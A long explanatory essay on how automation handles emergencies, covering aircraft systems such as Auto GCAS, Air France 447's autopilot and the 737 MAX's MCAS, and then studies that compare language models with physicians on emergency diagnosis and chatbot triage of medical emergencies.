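Several things made that harder to understand. The aircraft's computers rejected measurements of the wings' angle to the air whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide steering, also disappeared and returned several times. The BEA thought the flight director's commands to raise the nose might have influenced the co-pilot.

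Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or dealing with unreliable speed readings at high altitude, where the air is thin and an aircraft responds differently. The procedure they had practised was for lower altitudes. Casner and colleagues later found the same weakness in the Boeing 747 pilots they studied.

The BEA reviewed more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. Those crews kept control, although few of them followed the official procedure. Pilots therefore had a fairly good record in this rare situation before Air France 447. That accident is famous because its crew failed, so judging pilots by it alone would leave out all the crews who landed.

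### The ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a short 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about factories and power stations, where operators watched control panels and stepped in if something went wrong. Designers often saw the operator as the unreliable part and automated as much as they could. But they could automate only what they understood well enough to write down, so operators were left with the tasks the designers did not know how to automate.

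Operators also get less practice, so their manual skill fades. After some years of watching a machine control a process, an expert may become a beginner again. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary operation requires. On Air France 447, the autopilot handled the easy flying, then disconnected at night, near storms, while the instruments were giving false readings. The pilots had hardly ever flown by hand at cruising altitude.

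Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The operator in Uber's test car had a similar monitoring job, and she kept looking away. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. When it can no longer compensate, the person has to take over a process that is already far from normal.

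More training helps, but instructors can simulate only the failures they have thought of, and pilots soon learn to expect those. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have few chances to learn on the job. An airline has little reason to notice this need in an ordinary year, when the autopilot works and the pilots' fading skills cause no problems.

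Her argument applies to systems in which a machine does the routine work and a person has to take over at short notice, so it does not imply that machines should do less. Auto GCAS reverses these roles. The person flies, and the machine monitors for a rare event and pulls up when it occurs. Software suits that job better than people do, because its performance does not decline through boredom or lack of practice, provided that engineers can define the event in advance.

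### The 737 MAX

Automation can also fail by keeping control when it should give it up. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. The MAX had two sensors measuring the angle of the wings to the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The captain brought the nose back up with the switch on his control column, but each time MCAS reset and pushed it down again seconds later. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that this happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The crash killed 189 people. In March 2019, a similar false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines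 flight led to a crash that killed another 157, and regulators around the world grounded this type of aircraft.

Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash. It had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and cut power to the tail's electric motor within a few seconds. The night before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot riding in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. So people could handle the failure, but Boeing's safety case had depended on every crew diagnosing it quickly while several other warnings were going off.

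Boeing redesigned MCAS through ordinary changes to its written rules. The software now compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column.

### Why some of these systems worked

The data, the goal and the available action explain most of the difference between these outcomes.

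| System | Data in the emergency | Goal | Action it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS, 2016 | Sound | Miss the ground | Roll upright and climb |
| Autoland, 2025 | Sound, but no check on the pilots | Land at a suitable airport | Fly there and land |
| Air France 447's autopilot | Conflicting speeds | Hold course and height | Disconnect |
| MCAS, 2018 and 2019 | One false reading | Lower the nose when too high | Push down, repeatedly |

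Reliable data mattered most. MCAS had as narrow a purpose as Auto GCAS, but a false sensor reading made it keep pushing the nose down until the aircraft crashed. Auto GCAS was no help over South Korea once the power failed. A second sensor makes a false reading easier to catch, as Boeing's redesign shows, but ice affected all three of Air France 447's airspeed sources together.

An automatic action is safe if it does little damage when the diagnosis is wrong. A jet diving towards a hillside should pull up whether its pilot is unconscious, confused or distracted, so Auto GCAS does not need to determine the pilot's condition. MCAS pushed the nose down, which is safe near the ground only if the wings really are close to stalling. It therefore depended much more on a correct diagnosis, which it based on a single sensor.

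Air France 447's autopilot correctly rejected the conflicting airspeed readings, but it then handed control to two surprised pilots. The known safe response was to hold attitude and power steady, and conventional automation could in principle have done that for the minute or so that the readings were wrong. Designing it would have taken some care, because the same response could be dangerous if the aircraft had lost speed for some other reason.

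Autoland has a much broader task than Auto GCAS, since it has to choose an airport, fly an approach and handle crosswinds. Its designers therefore restricted its use to emergencies in which almost any attempt is better than none. A blocked runway would still leave it without a good action, and one flight is very little evidence of how often such problems would occur.

### Learned systems in the cockpit

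No learned system appeared to hold civil certification to control an aircraft by December 2026. Military testing is further ahead. In late 2025, an AI system aboard the X-62A, an experimental fighter, detected and evaded a simulated missile, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). In July, Stassis's *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026) reported that flights had begun with F-16s modified so that AI agents can fly them. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August that its agents had flown intercepts on the X-62A after three months of integration and ground tests.

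In these experimental flights, the software performed a demanding task with considerable skill, but a successful series of intercepts does not show how it would respond to blocked speed probes or a false horizon.

Neural networks are difficult to certify because the usual method requires engineers to list what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test both. An inspector can trace the trigger in Auto GCAS from the requirement to the calculation. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, so no line of code can be linked to a requirement such as "do not stall". The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance proposes building up experience in less critical uses first.

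Another option is run-time assurance, in which a learned system flies while simpler conventional software monitors a few limits and takes over if the aircraft is about to break one. Auto GCAS already does this for human pilots, and it could also protect a learned system against hitting the ground. Every other kind of mistake would need a separate rule, with its own reliable data and safe action.

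## An AI model and physicians on the same emergency department cases

Emergency physicians often have to make decisions with very little information. A new patient may come with a one-line complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note, and many conditions could explain all three. Nobody can write down in advance what every disease looks like, as engineers could for a dive towards the ground. Programs that follow written medical rules have existed for decades, but large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do better on difficult published cases.

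In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with physicians on the records of real emergency patients. The study appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026, but o1 dates from December 2024.

### One set of records, three moments

The researchers picked patients at random from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, and ended up with 76 cases. All were people whom the hospital went on to admit to general medicine or intensive care. The researchers divided each record at three moments:

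- Triage, when a nurse decides how soon a physician should see the patient. The record held the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note.
- The emergency physician's evaluation, which added the history of the illness, a physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's reasoning.
- Admission, which added the hospital team's own history, examination, assessment and plan.

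At each moment, two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished training) wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that might explain the illness. The researchers kept at most five conditions from each list. Each model answered only once at each moment in each case, so the scores do not measure how much its answers vary between runs.

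Two other attending physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and decided the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Software had put all the lists into the same format and spelled out abbreviations so that style would not reveal the author. This worked well. When asked who had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84 per cent of the lists and the other for 94 per cent.

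The graders scored each list of diagnoses from 0 to 5 on the Bond scale. A list gets 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, lower scores if it contains only looser matches, and 0 if nothing on it is close. The order of the list doesn't affect the score. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, gives an example from a published case. The patient had a rare infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*. An early version of o1 listed anthrax first, tularaemia second and the correct infection third, and scored 5.

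The main result is the share of lists that scored 4 or 5. The numbers of cases are calculated from the published percentages.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two moments but not at admission. The preprint had 79 cases and slightly lower scores. At triage, o1 scored 65.8 per cent and the physicians scored 54.4 and 48.1 per cent. The published version omits the word "superhuman", which the preprint used.

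### Why the physicians caught up

Averaged over both physicians, o1's lead was about the same at the first two moments and had halved by admission. It beat Physician 1 by nine cases, then eight, then two, and Physician 2 by 13, then 15, then nine. Brodeur and colleagues describe the lead as widest at triage, where information was scarcest, but that is true only for Physician 1.

There are several plausible reasons. With only a few facts available, diagnosis is largely a matter of remembering which diseases could fit them, and a language model has been trained on far more medical text than any physician has read. Later, test results rule out many of these diseases. The admission notes also include the treating team's assessment, which usually names the disease they suspect, so both o1 and the physicians could start from that diagnosis.

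The physicians' specialty may also matter. Both were internists, who mostly take over patients at admission. Kristen Panthagani, who is completing her training in emergency medicine, points out in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that they did worse than the model at the two stages emergency physicians normally handle and matched it at the one internists know best. With only two physicians, both from one specialty, the study cannot separate the effect of specialty from the other explanations.

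Whether the triage result counts as a failure of human judgement depends on how many diagnoses could have been made from the notes. Physician 1 missed 34 diagnoses at triage and 16 at admission, so much of the shortfall came from information that nobody had yet collected. But o1 got nine more cases right from the same notes, so some of the misses were avoidable. This is a fairly mild failure, caused by too little information. The physicians were writing second opinions from files, with no patients waiting and none of the interruptions or exhaustion of a real shift. In that respect they resemble the attentive-driver reference more than the average-human benchmark, which makes o1's lead more impressive.

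Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. The model identified the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, as a possible explanation, and it was right. The lupus was already in the record, and the difficulty was connecting it with the new symptoms. The researchers were working from old records, so the model's answer could not affect the patient's care. They also chose the case as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how often the model makes such catches.

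### Diagnoses that must not be missed

Panthagani writes that when she sees an emergency patient, she first wants to know whether they have something that could kill them. Naming the final diagnosis is not the main purpose of this first assessment. An emergency physician who can list only five possible conditions for chest pain will therefore list a heart attack ahead of heartburn, even though heartburn may be more likely.

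Suppose 100 people arrive with chest pain. Ninety-five have something minor, and five have a condition that could kill them that day. A program that lists the right diagnosis for 90 of the minor cases and two of the dangerous ones scores 92 per cent but misses three people who may die. A physician who lists mostly deadly possibilities might get only 60 of the minor cases right but all five of the dangerous ones, which is much safer despite the lower score of 65 per cent.

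Brodeur and colleagues did not report a miss rate for deadly conditions among the 76 emergency patients. Their closest test used cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching programme. For 18 of these cases, an earlier study had listed diagnoses that a physician must not miss. Given only the triage information, o1-preview, the early version of the model, named a median of 92 per cent of those diagnoses.

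The model's median was not significantly better than that of attending physicians, residents (doctors still in specialist training) or the older model GPT-4. The median also doesn't show that the model named 62 per cent or less in about a quarter of the cases. With so few cases, the study could have detected only a large difference between the model and the physicians. The result is therefore poor evidence that they are equally safe, and no evidence that the model is safer.

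### Higher scores on written cases

The study's most quoted figures come from its other experiments. These used vignettes and other written cases, and compared o1-preview mostly with physicians from earlier studies.

| Written cases | What the score measures | o1-preview | Physicians without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases in four stages | Perfect marks for written reasoning | 78 of 80 answers | 28 of 80 (attending physicians) |
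| 5 cases about managing patients | Median share of available points | 89% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median share of available points | 97% | 74% (not a significant difference) |

The marking scheme probably inflates the gap between 89 and 34 per cent. According to allenlimd's letter to *Science*, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the scheme gives points for each sensible item and, with few exceptions, takes none away for bad ones. A long answer therefore scores higher than a short one, even if the short one reflects better judgement. In another of the experiments, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The graders rated this plan "helpful", one step below full marks.

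Unnecessary hospital tests cost money, take time, and sometimes injure patients. A count of harmful suggestions would have been useful in the study. This objection applies less to the emergency cases because each list was limited to five conditions, although a physician who listed only three would still have had fewer chances to be right than a model that listed five.

Some evidence suggests that models err towards doing too much. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026), a prospective feasibility study, found that the model leaned towards admitting people and ordering more tests. That may be safe for one patient, but it could delay care for others in a full department.

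### What the physicians and the authors agree on

The authors accept many of the criticisms. They call their experiment a proof of concept and write that emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and whether to admit the patient, rather than the exact diagnosis. The triage record given to o1 already included the nurse's urgency rating, which is what triage is meant to determine.

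The model and the physicians in the study all worked from text. Nurses and physicians had already examined each patient and decided what to write down, which is very different from a patient typing symptoms into a chatbot. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, says that he hears the hesitation in a patient's voice and calls other people to investigate, and that the models are not good at this part of the work. He also doubts that o1 would have done so well with the much longer records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

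The study used only 76 cases, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for o1's triage score runs from about 56 to 77 per cent. Having only two physicians is a bigger weakness. At the second moment, o1 beat Physician 1 by eight cases and Physician 1 beat Physician 2 by seven, so a third physician could quite easily have matched the model. The graders also gave the same score only 54 per cent of the time before they discussed their differences.

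*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* partly addresses the complaint about specialty, because it compares AI models with emergency physicians. On 154 real emergency cases from a Chinese university hospital, 15 junior emergency physicians got the main diagnosis right 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent each for ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 and 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. A comparison with experienced emergency physicians is still missing.

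Neither study shows whether the models' errors are more common in particular groups of patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, notes that o1's mistakes might concentrate among elderly people or those with unusual symptoms. The Boston sample also includes only admitted patients, so it leaves out anyone the department wrongly sent home, unless they came back and were admitted.

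### Newer models on emergency cases

Buckley told *Science* that o1 is "kind of like ancient history now", according to Smithsonian magazine. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so a current one would probably score higher on the same records. But nobody appears to have repeated the Boston comparison with a 2026 model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but on 50 vignettes instead of patients' records.

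*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) uses 546 real admissions. Language-model agents diagnosed between 86.1 and 91.7 per cent of them correctly. Decision2Care, a faster system that gives a probability for every option it considers, reached 86.5 per cent. These scores are not comparable with o1's because the cases covered only 12 diseases. In the four cases where Decision2Care was confident but wrong, the researchers traced the decision to a single imaging report. MCAS on the 737 MAX had the same weakness of relying heavily on one source of data.

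Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, tested 21 language models and found them good at reaching a final diagnosis but poor at early, open-ended reasoning. This finding and o1's lead over physicians at triage in Boston can both be true. o1 also did worse at triage than at admission, but the physicians' triage scores were lower still.

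### Trials in working hospitals

A good second opinion helps a patient only if the physician asks for it and uses it well. On the six unpublished diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, but physicians who could consult it scored 76, barely above the 74 scored by physicians without it. On the management cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41 per cent, almost the same as GPT-4 alone, and Xing suspects that they deferred to it. If he is right, physicians can misuse an AI's advice by trusting it too little or too much.

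In a trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models that suggests diagnoses and treatments, the main problem was physicians' reluctance to use it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes the trial, which followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, according to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, and the researchers found no harm to patients. With only 100 outputs sampled, the true rate of inappropriate outputs could still be about 5 per cent.

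Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Specialist consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) earlier reported the developers' claim that the system cut an hour from admissions and 25 minutes from the wait for a specialist at Rambam hospital in Haifa. The trial gives this claim little support, although the claim covers six months of use and somewhat different measures.

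Over the four weeks, physicians' use of SHAKED fell from 68 per cent of patients to 30 per cent. The odds that a physician would open it also fell by 28 per cent with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a physician who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 7 per cent eight hours later. Yesil attributes this decline during shifts to fatigue, though crowding or a different mix of patients late in a shift could have contributed. Physicians rarely consulted the system at the end of a long shift, when they were probably most likely to make a mistake.

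Rodman thinks the most obvious use for this technology is to warn physicians early when they are going in the wrong direction. Like Auto GCAS, such a system would not depend on a tired person remembering to switch it on, but it would need to avoid false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that physicians are about to make a serious error with 20 of every 1,000 patients. A system that catches 15 of these errors and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980 patients would raise 113 alarms, 98 of them false, and physicians might soon stop reading them.

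The most encouraging result so far concerns triage. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of an AI tool that supports nurses' triage decisions. Nurses using the tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. This evaluation tested something much closer to the real decision than a list of five diagnoses.

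No randomised trial of a language model's diagnoses in an emergency department seems to have reported patient outcomes by early December 2026. The most similar large trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, took place in Kenya. Researchers randomly assigned 103 primary care clinical officers to work with or without a language model and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without AI. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI group but was still compatible with no effect. The researchers found no sign that the model had harmed anyone.

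Even a worthwhile improvement is hard to detect when failures are this uncommon. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group, over twice the size of the Kenyan groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. It would need more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients.

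## ChatGPT Health and the recognition of medical emergencies

Unlike o1 in the Boston study, a chatbot answering someone at home about chest pain has no clinical notes, and no clinician checks its answer before the person acts on it. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A few of them need to go to hospital immediately.

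OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, to a limited group of users in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the first independent test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Their main finding was that it under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies. The figure is accurate for the 64 answers it is based on, but it is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

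### What the study tested

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to rate the urgency of the 60 vignettes on a four-level scale. They accepted only one level as correct for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

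ChatGPT Health answered 16 versions of each vignette, each in a new conversation, for a total of 960 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a misleading remark such as a friend's reassurance, and whether it mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance. The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first.

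These are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

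ChatGPT Health did worst on the least and most urgent cases. It often told people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home, though it never sent any of them to an emergency department. Under-triage, which means treating a case as less urgent than it is, is more dangerous because a missed emergency can kill someone, while an unnecessary appointment mostly wastes time and money.

One of the emergencies was an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had got only partial relief from using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly high, which during an asthma attack can mean that the patient is tiring and their breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing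 a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In Waymo's flood incident, the software also detected the danger but did too little about it.

The chatbot did much better with textbook emergencies. In another test, it recommended emergency care in all 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery).

The researchers also checked whether a banner with a crisis helpline appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts, and it did for only 4 of 14 vignettes. The banner was clearly inconsistent. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. According to the study's supplement, it appeared for one of six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind and two of six comparable vignettes without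 a method. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted because the banner seemed less reliable for patients with a method in mind, but a difference of one vignette is weak evidence for this.

### How a friend's remark changed the advice

People often ask a friend or relative about their symptoms before asking a professional, so the researchers added remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to half the messages to test whether ChatGPT Health would anchor on them (give them too much weight). Most of the remarks gave false reassurance, but a few raised false alarms.

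The remarks clearly affected the answers to vignettes for which two levels were acceptable. ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 8 of 240 answers without a remark (3.3 per cent) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3 per cent). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

The advice changed four times as often, although the odds ratio of 11.7 could be misread as 12 times. The odds ratio calculated directly from the counts is about 4.5. The published figure is higher because the statistical model allows for the advice being much easier to change in some vignettes than in others. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 answers that changed with a remark were still medically acceptable.

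In vignettes that had one correct answer and called for at least urgent care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly less often with a remark (15 of 112 answers) than without one (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows that a remark can change a close decision, but not that it makes ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, did show that more dangerous effect. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave it a vignette about diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The model recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a misleading remark, but in only one of the eight that included such a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. This is a single vignette, but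 models seem to vary a lot in how susceptible they are to anchoring.

### Two conditions behind the 52 per cent

The 64 emergency answers all came from four vignettes, which described just two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, with and without measurements. The supplement shows how often ChatGPT Health missed each one:

| Emergency | Missed with measurements | Missed with symptoms only |
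|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency in 27 of 32 answers, although the study's abstract mentions it alongside failing breathing. All five misses came when the message included laboratory results, perhaps because some of those results were normal and the chatbot treated them as reassuring.

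Adding the four textbook emergencies lowers the overall rate to 33 of 192, or 17 per cent. Testing only asthma would raise it to 88 per cent. None of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions. A realistic estimate would weight each condition by how often users have it, much as the Michigan researchers weighted their simulated crashes.

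The 16 versions of each vignette also provide less evidence than 16 different patients would. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that the variations mostly did not affect the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the model 960 times. A chatbot that misjudges one asthma attack will mostly make the same mistake when the patient's race and insurance change.

### The same vignettes in four formats

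Fraile Navarro and colleagues wanted to know how much of the result came from the test itself. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the basic version of each, without misleading remarks or obstacles. They tried four formats:

- The original prompt, which required a letter.
- The original wording without the instructions on how to answer, so that the models replied in prose.
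- The same facts rewritten as a patient might put them, with a reply in prose.
- The patient's wording, with a reply of exactly one letter.

A physician checked the rewritten messages, and the researchers replaced eight whose content or urgency had changed. Two AI models graded the prose replies on the original four-level scale. The next table shows how often the replies to the four emergency vignettes counted as "go to the emergency department now". Where a cell has two numbers, the graders disagreed.

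| Emergency | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient's wording, prose | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
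| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

With the same models and medical facts, the under-triage rate in these emergencies therefore ranged from 17 to 50 per cent depending on the format. Across all 60 vignettes, the format mattered much less, and accuracy stayed between 79 and 84 per cent.

Much of the difference comes from converting prose replies into letters on the scale. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check them. The scale has no letter for this advice. "Within 24–48 hours" is later than the models recommended, and "now" leaves out the condition. The graders were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often chose "within 24–48 hours", which counts as a missed emergency.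 When the case was in the patient's wording and the models replied in prose, every miss was of this kind.

A patient without a glucose meter who followed that advice would go straight to hospital, so calling it a miss seems too harsh. But the advice is not quite as safe as "go now", because someone who notices only "get seen today" might wait until the evening. The models also wrote a new reply for each format, so some may really have given less urgent advice in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

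Letting models answer in prose can also improve the result. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers used an asthma case that AI models had helped to write. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 improved from 4 of 25 to 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts in both formats. Requiring a letter made some models look unsafe in this case and safer in the later test, so neither format is reliably fairer.

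Physicians also disagreed about the correct answer. The three who rated the original vignettes considered the asthma case that described only symptoms to be an emergency. The physician who audited the replication thought a less urgent recommendation was also defensible for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they work. They instead compared their results with its published answers to the four basic vignettes, of which it missed one. This comparison overstates ChatGPT Health's performance, because it recommended emergency care in only one of the 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma vignette, and that version happened to be the basic one.

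The replication also provides some evidence that ChatGPT Health had a real weakness. When the original prompt was used for asthma with measurements included, the six other models recommended emergency care in all 12 answers, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16, so the prompt alone can't explain the gap. In January the product ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model, which may partly explain it.

### Psychiatric emergencies and stated confidence

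In March and April 2026, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose models on 112 mental health vignettes, covering conditions such as depression, psychosis and confusion (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026). A quarter of the vignettes described emergencies, and the models underestimated the urgency in 23 of their 415 answers to these, or 5.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9 per cent).

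The models stated high confidence in all 23 of the emergencies they missed, but they also did so in 95.6 per cent of all their ratings. Even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, there would be about a 36 per cent chance of all 23 misses having high confidence. The result shows that stated confidence is nearly useless as a warning, but it does not show that the models were especially sure of their worst mistakes.

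Of the models' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, whereas ChatGPT Health mostly erred in the opposite direction. The models that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate urgency more. This suggests that some of the difference between models comes from how readily they rate a case as urgent, rather than how well they understand it. A company can make its model more cautious, but this also produces more false alarms.

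The missed cases resemble the asthma attack because in both tests the models gave too much weight to the absence of a familiar danger sign. In the missed cases, the models often recognised that someone was deteriorating badly but recommended waiting a day or two because the person was not violent or actively suicidal.

The answer format made little difference. The models recognised 94.4 per cent of emergencies when they used the four-level scale and 96.2 per cent when the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead. However, the conditions were favourable to the models. AI models wrote the vignettes and messages, and a typical message ran to 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision. A person in crisis is unlikely to write such a complete message. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot.

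### When members of the public ask the questions

The tests so far measure a model's answer to a complete description, but a patient has to describe the problem first and decide what to do afterwards. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the whole process with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and how urgently the patient needed care. Some could talk to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group could use any source they liked.

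When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent of cases, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for people using them. The users did no better than the control group on either measure.

Some of this loss came from the participants, who left out important symptoms or did not follow correct advice, and some came from the models. For example, two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

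People were the main source of error in naming the condition, where accuracy was at least 60 percentage points lower when they used the models than when the models worked alone. In judging urgency, which matters more in an emergency, the models alone were already wrong in about 44 per cent of cases, and involving a person lowered accuracy by only about another 12 points. It also seems unfair to blame patients for not knowing which symptoms matter, since a good triage nurse asks about them.

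Both OpenAI and Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that conversation would let a chatbot ask such questions and correct its first impression. Participants in Bean's study could converse with the models, but this did not help enough. However, those models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they could not check their own symptoms when a model asked about something the scenario did not mention.

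### How often people get triage wrong

Emergency departments make many triage errors too. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million visits to 21 US emergency departments. They estimate that staff assigned the wrong urgency in about a third of visits and identified only 66 per cent of critically ill patients. The review *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites research in which emergency departments triaged around 60 per cent of cases accurately and rated about 23 per cent as less urgent than they were.

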